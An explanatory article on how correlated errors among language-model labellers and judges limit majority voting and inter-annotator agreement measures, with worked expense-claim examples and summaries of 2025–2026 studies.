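effective number of votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The correlation in this example is 0.57, so the three models are worth 1.4 independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula describes an average of errors and is exact for raw errors only if they have equal variance. The formula is a rough guide for votes.

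Real panels also provide fewer independent votes than they have judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for products in online shops. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another prompt for the same model helped less than adding a model from a new family.

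The *SynthAVE* panel still did better than each of its judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), however, nine models from seven families did tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another, and the panel was not meaningfully better than its best member on any dataset.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for mistakes that models share in three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, where many models answer the same multiple-choice questions. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves.

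Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To exclude this, Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong, and asked how often they had chosen the same wrong answer:

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers the chance rate to one in nine. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Chance is easy to exceed, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had studied separately would also tend to choose the same ones.

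For the résumés, the researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and compared the differences across models. For two typical models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models err alike, because a mistake by the human rater counts as an error that the models share. If the rater was too harsh on a résumé, for example, every model appears too generous.

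Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The regression implies about 74% for two such models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Kim and colleagues infer that models are converging as they improve. Another possible explanation is that better models miss mainly hard questions, including those with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

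Models bought from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one model grades another's answers, because the judge accepts wrong answers that match its own. When Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

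If the company in the three-model example used one of its models to mark another, the marked model would score 82% if the two models' errors were independent and 92% if they shared the 6% blind spot. Its true accuracy is 90% in both cases.

### Rejected by every firm

When many organisations use similar models, they can all make the same mistake about the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated this with their résumé ratings. Up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest.

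If the 20 firms chose applicants at random, each applicant would have a 75% chance of being rejected by any one firm and a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of being rejected by all of them. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20 available, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Restricting the firms to one company's models, or to each company's latest, raised that share somewhat. If every firm used the same model with the same prompt, they would all reject the same 75% of applicants.

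Some of the 20% may have been rejected correctly. The résumés came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), and a good model should rate a consultant poorly for a web developer's job. The simulation counts rejections but does not measure whether they were mistakes, so it shows that the models rank applicants similarly, but not that a fifth of applicants were wrongly rejected.

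Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm had one post and each applicant could accept one job. In this market, a single shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those it favoured received several offers and could choose the firm they liked best. The number of applications someone sent also mattered less. Sending 30 instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

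Among the arrangements that used models, the worst for the firms was sharing one model picked at random, because the best applicants were then less likely to find a job. The firms did best when they used the latest model from each company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

### Forecasts and Colombian law

Most of the models Kim and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024. The newest were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best available models.

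Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even stronger correlations, though the models are about as old. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which by Kish's formula makes three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Excluding the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation (0.78).

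Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range from earlier research. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the human figures come from different questions. An error here is the difference between the forecast and what happened, so a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions have more surprising outcomes than others. But bad luck does not explain all of the models' errors, because the Metaculus community's combined forecasts were much more accurate on the same questions.

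In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
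| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help", which is true for anyone who already knew that Gemini was the best model. But the vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, and much more accurate than a model picked at random. Shared mistakes still made the vote much less accurate than it could have been. If the 15 models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

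The last row of the table is less impressive than it seems, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues take the row to mean that the models can collectively answer nearly all the questions, and that voting fails to extract those answers.

Problems with the questions also caused some of the shared failures. Of the ten hardest questions, two depended on a resolution that the models had not received, one concerned a ruling issued after their training, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

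The researchers grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and the strongest models were grouped together regardless of who made them. Claude Opus, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate models make similar errors, but it is weak support because models that are usually right will usually agree.

### Inferring the true label from the votes

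A simple vote gives every model equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that gives better labellers more weight without needing gold labels. It first treats the majority label for each item as provisionally true. It then estimates each labeller's sensitivity and specificity against those labels, and uses the estimates to calculate how likely each item is to be positive. It re-estimates sensitivity and specificity using these probabilities instead of the majority labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

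The method assumes that labellers' errors are independent once the true label is known. A flag from the expense agent multiplies the odds that a claim is ineligible by 18, from 1:9 to 2:1. If a second agent with the same error rates also flags the claim, the method multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 36:1. But if the second agent always makes the same mistakes as the first, its flag adds no information, and the odds should stay at 2:1.

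Shared mistakes can also distort the method's estimates of how accurate each labeller is, because those estimates depend on agreement with the other labellers. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026), 11 models sorted 1,000 news items into four topics. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with the majority most often, on 97.4% of items, but was only the sixth most accurate model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, although only one model agreed with the majority less often. A method that starts from the majority label would initially rate Grok as more accurate than Gemini.

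Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example in which assuming independence reverses the best answer. Three labellers vote 0 or 1, and each true label is equally likely beforehand. Labellers 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, while labeller 2 tends to differ from both. On one item the votes are 0, 1 and 1:

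| | If the true label is 0 | If the true label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 votes 0 | 8.5% | 72.0% |
| Labeller 2 votes 1 | 2.8% | 38.3% |
| Labeller 3 votes 1 | 98.0% | 25.5% |
| All three, if independent (the product) | 0.23% | 7.0% |
| All three, in fact | 0.48% | 0.02% |

Multiplying the separate rates gives a probability of 0.968 that the true label is 1, but the correct probability is 0.038. The error comes entirely from treating the votes as independent, since each individual rate is correct. These labellers almost never produce this combination of votes when the true label is 1.

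The example is extreme, and the combination occurs in only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible combinations, the paper's probabilities imply that the independence rule would be right about 84% of the time and the best possible rule about 86%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence one another. For each pair of labellers, the model adds a number for how strongly they tend to vote together. In the simpler version, these numbers are the same whatever the true label, and the result is still a weighted vote, but the weights allow for the overlap between labellers. In the fuller version, the numbers depend on the true label, so the pattern of agreement is evidence about that label. For example, if some models flag a claim together only when it has a foreign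 receipt, their agreement may be evidence that the flag is wrong.

The researchers tested both versions with six models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges assessed whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. This is how often each way of combining their votes gave the right label:

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
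|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, simpler version | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, fuller version | 90% | 79% | 68% |

A gain of seven or eight points over the weighted vote is large for a change only in how the votes are combined. The method needs no gold labels, but for these results it was trained on 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. The comparison covers only ways of combining the judges, so it doesn't show whether the best judge alone would have done as well.

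No method of this kind can find a mistake that every model makes. If all three of the company's models flag every foreign receipt, they vote the same way on a valid foreign claim as on an ineligible one. The company can tell the two claims apart only with a gold label.

### Models that disagree and still share mistakes

Other evidence suggests that models differ quite a bit. Yang and Wang measured disagreements between models, and in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of texts. Even models from the same family disagreed.

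The widest disagreement was in anthropology. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. One task was to say whether people sang, danced, prayed, chanted, marched or otherwise moved in unison. The models' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.23, compared with 0.57 for human coders.

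Two of the seven were very small models, with three and four billion parameters, and the smaller one marked nearly every behaviour as present in nearly every text. A labeller that almost always gives the label "present" has a kappa close to zero with any other labeller. But that model does not fully explain the low agreement, because even if its kappa with each of the others was zero, the remaining pairs would average only about 0.32.

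The models differed on which texts described people moving in unison, but most of them tended to find this behaviour in texts where it was absent. The human coders more often missed it.

Frequent disagreement and shared mistakes are compatible because they concern different items. With yes-or-no labels and two equally accurate models:

share of items on which they disagree = 2 × (error rate − share that both get wrong)

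Here are two models that are each 80% accurate:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 70% |
| They disagree | 32% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 10% |

In the last column, the two models share many of their errors even though they disagree on one item in five. Half of each model's mistakes are also made by the other, and both are wrong on the same item two and a half times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.375, close to the average in *SynthAVE*. To find out whether two models fail independently, a team therefore needs gold labels to separate the items both models get right from those both get wrong.

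*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) bases a test on this difference. It adds nine models one at a time and counts how many of 2,005 questions about cancer treatment at least one of them gets right. If an added model solves few new questions, the models may be near-copies of one another. But if the models also often differ in which questions they get right, the researchers take the small gain as a sign of a shared blind spot.

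Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous items. When Nakamura and colleagues disagreed about how to label a text, the models they tested also disagreed much more with one another, and most were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. So models may differ a lot on borderline claims and still all make the same mistake on claims that a careful clerk would find easy.

### When a vote helps

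Voting is most useful when nobody knows which model is best. De-Marcos and colleagues had their 11 models label 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. These are the F1 scores:

| Task | Best single model | Its score | Vote's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of encyclopaedia entry | GPT-5.1 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Topic of news items | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.913 | 0.874 |
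| Purpose of scientific citations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.819 | 0.791 |

The vote ranked between second and fourth on each of the four tasks, and three different models ranked first on at least one. A team without gold labels could not have known which model to choose. A team with a few hundred gold labels could often find a model that does at least as well as the vote, and would then pay for one model instead of 11.

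A majority vote can be more accurate than the best single model when the models are about equally good and their errors are only weakly correlated. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) traces this limit to 1969 research on combining forecasts. Adding weak models to a strong one can lower accuracy, even if they make different mistakes, because they can outvote the strong model.

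Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 15.4 for similar groups chosen without regard to diversity. When at least four of the five models had to agree before the group gave an answer, the difference nearly disappeared (5.0 against 5.1).

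Prompting a model to imitate different people, or running it several times, tends to be a poor substitute for using a different model. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) prompted models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' own writing and dissertations, but the labels hardly varied. They varied much more between models from different providers. Goodall and colleagues ran the same prompt ten times and took the most common answer, which typically raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02.

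Split votes can also show which labels a person should check. When three models labelled 825 utterances in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, accuracy was highest where all three agreed and lowest where all three differed. The benefit of checking split votes depends on how independent the errors are. With independent errors, the three 90% accurate models would split on 2,700 of the 10,000 claims, and if a clerk checked those without error, only 10 wrong labels would remain. With the 6% blind spot, the models would split on about 1,150 claims. The clerk would correct about 50 labels but miss the other 600 mistakes, because all three models agree on them.

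## Why agreement between labellers does not show accuracy

Agreement is easy to measure because it requires no gold labels. A company can run its agent twice, or run two agents, and count the matches. But when several models give a claim the same wrong label, that also counts as a match.

The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, separates three properties that people often lump together as "reliability":

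| Property | What it compares | In the expense example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | One labeller's labels for the same items on different occasions | The agent labels the March claims twice |
| Reproducibility | Labels from different people or models, working independently from the same instructions | A second agent or a clerk applies the same travel policy |
| Accuracy | Labels and a trusted standard | Auditors compare the agent's labels with gold labels |

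Krippendorff ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence and stability as the weakest, but recommends reproducibility, or agreement between labellers, for most work because a trusted standard seldom exists for more than a small sample. This requires the labellers to be independent. Labellers who discuss difficult cases or share undocumented training reach deceptively high agreement, and language models that make the same mistakes can reach it without any discussion.

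### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both labellers. Two clerks who each flagged 10% of claims at random, without reading them, would still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller uses each category. The expense agent flags 13.5% of claims and the auditors marked 10% as ineligible in the gold labels, so chance agreement is 0.135 × 0.10 + 0.865 × 0.90 = 0.792. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Observed agreement here is 0.945, so kappa is (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.74.

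Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha works with any number of labellers, with missing labels and with ordered categories. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated 40 newspaper articles from 0 to 3 on how likely each made a political challenger's victory seem. Alpha was 0.76 when calculated for ordered ratings and 0.48 when calculated for unrelated categories. The ordered figure was higher because most disagreements were only one step apart.

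Hayes and Krippendorff also object that some kinds of disagreement raise kappa. If one labeller consistently flags more than the other, chance agreement falls and kappa rises. Alpha avoids this by pooling everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement. For the expense agent, the difference between kappa (0.736) and alpha (0.735) is negligible.

Neither measure detects a shared mistake. Suppose the company buys a second agent with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first:

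| | Second agent makes identical errors | Second agent's errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each agent | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Raw agreement | 100% | 89.7% |
| Kappa between the agents | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Claims that both mislabel | 550 | about 33 |

The agents with identical errors have a perfect kappa, yet both are wrong on 5.5% of claims. The agents with a kappa of 0.56 are more useful together because they disagree on nearly every claim that either one gets wrong, so comparing their labels exposes those mistakes.

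Labellers can agree and still be wrong, so their rate of disagreement gives only a minimum for their error rate. When two agents give different yes-or-no labels, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models that classified argument structure all agreed on 79.2% of items, with an alpha of 0.71. If every item has one right label, at least one model was wrong on each of the other 20.8%, so the models' average error rate was at least 6.9%. It could be higher, because all three models could have given the same wrong label to any number of the items they agreed on.

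### The same answer to a slightly different question

Stability can be high even when a small change to the task would alter many labels. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 versions of the task, all reasonable. Some versions asked about both categories in one request, some presented six tweets at a time, and some asked the model how confident it was. The researchers ran each version three times:

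| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the same model and version | 0.91 |
| Same model, different versions | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority label of human annotators | 0.54 |

Every model showed the same order. Across all combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A researcher who repeated only one combination would have seen almost the same result each time and had no reason to suspect so wide a range. For offensive language, the usual 95% interval was about 1.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, but allowing for the choice of model and version widened this to 12.8 points.

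The models' stated confidence was little help, and it tracked agreement with the model's own repeated answers more closely than agreement with people. Asking for it also changed the labels, raising the rate of "offensive language" labels by 2.3 points. People's labels changed with the version of the task too, but their rates varied only about half as much as the models'.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's labels. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had two older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, use them to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across the prompts. On average, two prompts produced the same label 71% of the time. Taking a majority vote over ten prompts raised agreement between such votes to about 95% and improved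 accuracy by about 9%.

Voting helped because the most common label was usually the right one. Liu warns that where a model leans towards a wrong label, voting can make its labels more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose each wording leads the agent to mislabel a foreign receipt seven times in ten, independently of the other wordings. The labels from two wordings then match on 58% of those receipts. The labels from two majority votes, each over 11 different wordings, match on 86%, but a majority vote labels only 8% of the receipts correctly, compared with 30% for a single wording.

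Liu's other task, rating the truthfulness of political statements on a six-point scale, came closer to this. The models matched the fact-checkers' exact rating only about 30% of the time, but two prompts led to the same rating between 46% and 71% of the time. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency", though the lower end of that range is not very consistent.

### When positives are rare

Kappa depends on prevalence as well as on the labeller. Here is the expense agent compared with the gold labels at four levels of prevalence, with sensitivity fixed at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95:

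| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 79.2% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 0.03 |

When half the claims are ineligible, kappa equals J. As ineligible claims become rarer, chance agreement rises towards raw agreement and kappa falls sharply, even though the agent classifies each kind of claim as accurately as before. Someone comparing kappas from two departments could therefore conclude that the agent was much worse in one, when only the share of ineligible claims differed.

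Raw agreement also looks better than it is when one label is rare. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models judge chatbots' answers to medical questions. One task was to say whether an answer suggested laboratory tests or a specialist. Llama and Olmo agreed on 97.58% of answers, with a kappa of 0.000. Olmo and Qwen agreed slightly less often, on 96.24%, but their kappa was 0.375.

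All the published figures for this task are consistent with Llama having labelled every answer "no". Its agreement with Olmo would then equal the share of answers that Olmo labelled "no". If so, Olmo labelled 2.4% of answers "yes" and Qwen 3.8%, but only 1.2% were labelled "yes" by both. Across all the tasks, the average kappa between models was 0.118.

The disagreements also affected the study's conclusions. According to Olmo's labels, one chatbot recommended seeing a doctor more often when the patient's question lacked detail, but according to Qwen's labels it did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant.

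*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) found a similar gap with six somewhat newer models, which judged a chatbot's answers on subjects such as finance. In English, the models had 74% raw agreement on whether an answer was safe, with an alpha of −0.04. On whether the chatbot explained its answer, raw agreement was only slightly higher, at 77%, but alpha was 0.54. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot was an unsuitable source of such advice, so the low alpha reflected a real difference in standards.

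Other researchers regard low kappas on rare categories mainly as a statistical artefact. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares how Gemini 3 Flash and people identify rule violations by coding agents. Kappa was 0.85 for one kind of violation and about zero for two rare kinds. The paper attributes the near-zero values largely to the rarity of those violations. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa because of this artefact.

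These alternatives can give a useless labeller a high score. With two categories, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1. At 1% prevalence, the expense agent scores 0.90 and a program that passes every claim unread scores 0.98. AC1 also ranks the program higher, at 0.99 against 0.95, whereas kappa gives the program zero. Kappa is a poor measure of the agent's underlying ability, but it is a reasonable warning about the agent's flags, only 15% of which are correct at that prevalence. A team with gold labels can avoid choosing between these statistics by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately. A team without them can at least report how many items both labellers flagged and how many only one did.

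### Models that agree with people

The best case for trusting agreement is the finding by Nakamura and colleagues that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. They measured agreement with alpha and split their 14 political science studies by how well the three researchers agreed. This table leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B:

| | Average alpha among the people | Alpha between each model and the people |
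|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The result also held with more detailed instructions. On a 12-category dataset of political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three researchers averaged 0.46.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five specialists to label selected texts from two of the studies. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided. Disagreement between models can therefore help a team find items that are hard for experts too.

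These results make it hard to reject a recent model's labels just because they differ from one careful person's. But the human standard was not especially high. The three researchers had no training or trial round for the tasks, and they acknowledge a trained team would probably agree more. An alpha of 0.28 is also easy to match. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the researchers agreed on more than 85% of texts but had alphas below 0.45. With 100 texts per study, changing one label could shift such an alpha considerably.

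He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested agreement by replacing one person at a time with a model and checking whether the group's alpha stayed about the same. It did for film ratings, but the test could not establish this for fact-checking. A model can pass too easily if the people barely agree. If the group's alpha is zero, even a labeller that answered at random would pass.

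Matching human agreement also leaves the direction of the errors unknown. Consider two agents, each with a kappa of 0.60 against the expense company's gold labels:

| | Ineligible claims missed | Eligible claims flagged | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 545 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Suspicious agent | 0 | 1,059 | 20.6% |

One agent reports less than half the true rate of 10%, and the other reports more than double it. Kappa also does not show whether the errors fall mainly on sales staff or office staff. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, agreement among human annotators did not predict which conclusions would be wrong.

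Replacing people with a model that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other can still change a total. If 20 clerks share 10,000 claims, some may be too strict and others too lenient, so their mistakes partly cancel. A single model applies the same tendency to every claim, so its mistakes are less likely to cancel.

### When the gold label is itself a judgement

Measuring accuracy requires a standard, and the standard is often a person's opinion. Suppose the company tested a perfect agent against labels from a clerk with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The clerk would flag 1,350 claims, of which 900 were ineligible, and the agent would flag all 1,000 ineligible claims. The agent would appear to have a sensitivity of only 67%, because it flagged 900 of the clerk's 1,350 claims. A worse agent that copied all the clerk's mistakes would score 100%.

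The clerk in that example gets the right label wrong, but some items may have no single right label because the rule supports more than one. If the travel policy allows hotels at a "reasonable" price, two auditors can read the same receipt carefully and reach different decisions. Calling either label a misclassification makes sense only after someone with the authority to interpret the policy has decided what "reasonable" means.

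A majority vote among human coders produces a single gold label but does not remove the ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues found that models agreed more with the majority label of three researchers than with each researcher individually, by about 0.08 on alpha. They caution that the majority label is not necessarily more accurate, since it may override a defensible minority reading. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) therefore compares models with the level of agreement among experts as well as with a single label treated as true.

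Clearer instructions can settle some of these cases. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a study of how presidents' advisers discussed foreign adversaries, adding more precise definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the three human labellers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with these labellers. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

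Simplifying a rule to increase agreement can also make it less accurate. For example, two programs that label a résumé as a police officer's whenever it contains the word "officer" will always agree, but both will misclassify compliance officers as police.

### Separating ambiguity from model error

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. They used four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. Two graduate students labelled a small sample of items that already had gold labels, using the same instructions as the models. The method counts errors of one step separately from larger ones, and for each kind calculates:

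task-driven error = model's error rate × people's error rate / (model's error rate + people's error rate)

The rest of the model's error is treated as model-specific. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, that part shrank, but the task-driven part changed by less than one percentage point on every task. They conclude that better models have little effect on errors caused by the task's ambiguity.

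Some of that stability comes from the formula. If people depart from the gold label on 10% of items and a model does on 30%, the formula attributes 7.5 points to the task and 22.5 to the model. If a better model errs on 20%, the formula attributes 6.7 points to the task and 13.3 to the model. The task-driven part barely changes, whatever the reason for the improvement. The formula uses only overall rates, so it does not measure whether people and the model err on the same items. Even if a model had the same error rate as the people, the formula would class half of its errors as model-specific.

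The distinction between small and large errors may be more useful in practice. When the students rated how far a teacher built on a pupil's remark, they were often one step away from the gold label, and using 200 labelled examples to improve the prompt raised the model's accuracy substantially. When they classified tutors' teaching moves, their errors were mostly larger, and better prompting helped very little. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that examples can clarify the boundary between neighbouring labels more easily than they can correct a misunderstanding of what the labels mean.

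A more direct approach is to identify the ambiguous items. Nakamura and colleagues propose having people review a random sample for texts with more than one defensible label, and using disagreement between models to help estimate how many such texts are in the rest. The analyst then calculates the total twice, first counting every ambiguous item as negative, then counting them all as positive.

Suppose 400 of the company's 10,000 claims depend on what "reasonable" means, and the auditors marked 150 of those as ineligible. The other 850 claims they marked as ineligible are clearly so. The true rate is between 8.5% and 12.5%, depending on how the company interprets its policy. The agent's rate of 13.5% is outside that range, so ambiguity alone cannot explain it.

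Suppose also that 200 of the agent's 550 apparent errors fall on the ambiguous claims. The agent then made 350 errors on the 9,600 clear claims (3.6%), and a better model or prompt might correct these. For the other 400 claims, the company first has to decide how much it is willing to pay for a hotel room.

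## When labelling changes over time

A clerk who sorts expense claims all year may be stricter in December than in January without noticing. Content analysts call this coder drift, a gradual change in how someone applies a rule that has stayed the same. It is a failure of what Krippendorff calls stability. Researchers look for it by having people relabel some of the old items.

School testing has a long-standing routine for checking whether scoring changes over time. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know, reuses some questions from earlier assessments. NAEP's *Scoring Monitoring* explains that staff check scoring agreement on those questions across years, which they call trend scoring. Raters score old answers again, and NCES, the federal agency responsible for NAEP, calculates exact agreement, a correlation and kappa for those answers.

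Drift among trained raters can be small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary by the scoring company Measurement Incorporated of its own research, reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on pupils' final scores was less than one point, on tests with a range of 432 to 582 points.

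Rescoring can also produce drift that isn't there. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example in which answers earn 1 or 2 points. On rescoring, half of the answers in each group get a 1 and half get a 2. The apparent result depends entirely on which answers the testers picked:

| Original scores of 100 rescored answers | Average before | Average after | Apparent conclusion |
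|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | Raters have become stricter |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | Raters have become more lenient |

Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by taking the answers that first received a given score and comparing their new scores with the second scores that raters gave such answers at the time. A company makes a similar mistake if it tests an update only on claims that the old version labelled correctly, because those labels can only get worse.

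### The agent, the claims or the people

An agent's labels can shift because its model, prompt, settings or the documents it looks up have changed. They can also shift because the items it labels have changed, or because people have learned how the agent applies the rule and write to suit it.

Suppose an update lowers the expense agent's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 and leaves its sensitivity at 0.90. The agent now wrongly flags 630 eligible claims a year instead of 450, and the apparent rate rises from 13.5% to 15.3%. With 10,000 claims in each year, chance is a very unlikely explanation (the 95% interval for the rise is 0.8 to 2.8 points). An analyst who corrects the total for the agent's known error rates, but uses the rates from before the update, gets

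(0.153 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 12.1%

The true rate is still 10%. The company would report that ineligible claims had risen by a fifth, although employees had done nothing differently.

A change in the claims can produce the same figures. In the earlier comparison of two groups, the agent's specificity was 0.98 for office staff and 0.92 for sales staff, and each group filed half the claims. If the sales staff's share rose to five-sixths, the overall specificity would fall to 0.93 with no change to the agent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls a change in the inputs data drift and distinguishes it from concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. Raising the hotel limit would cause concept drift, because some receipts that were ineligible last year would now be eligible.

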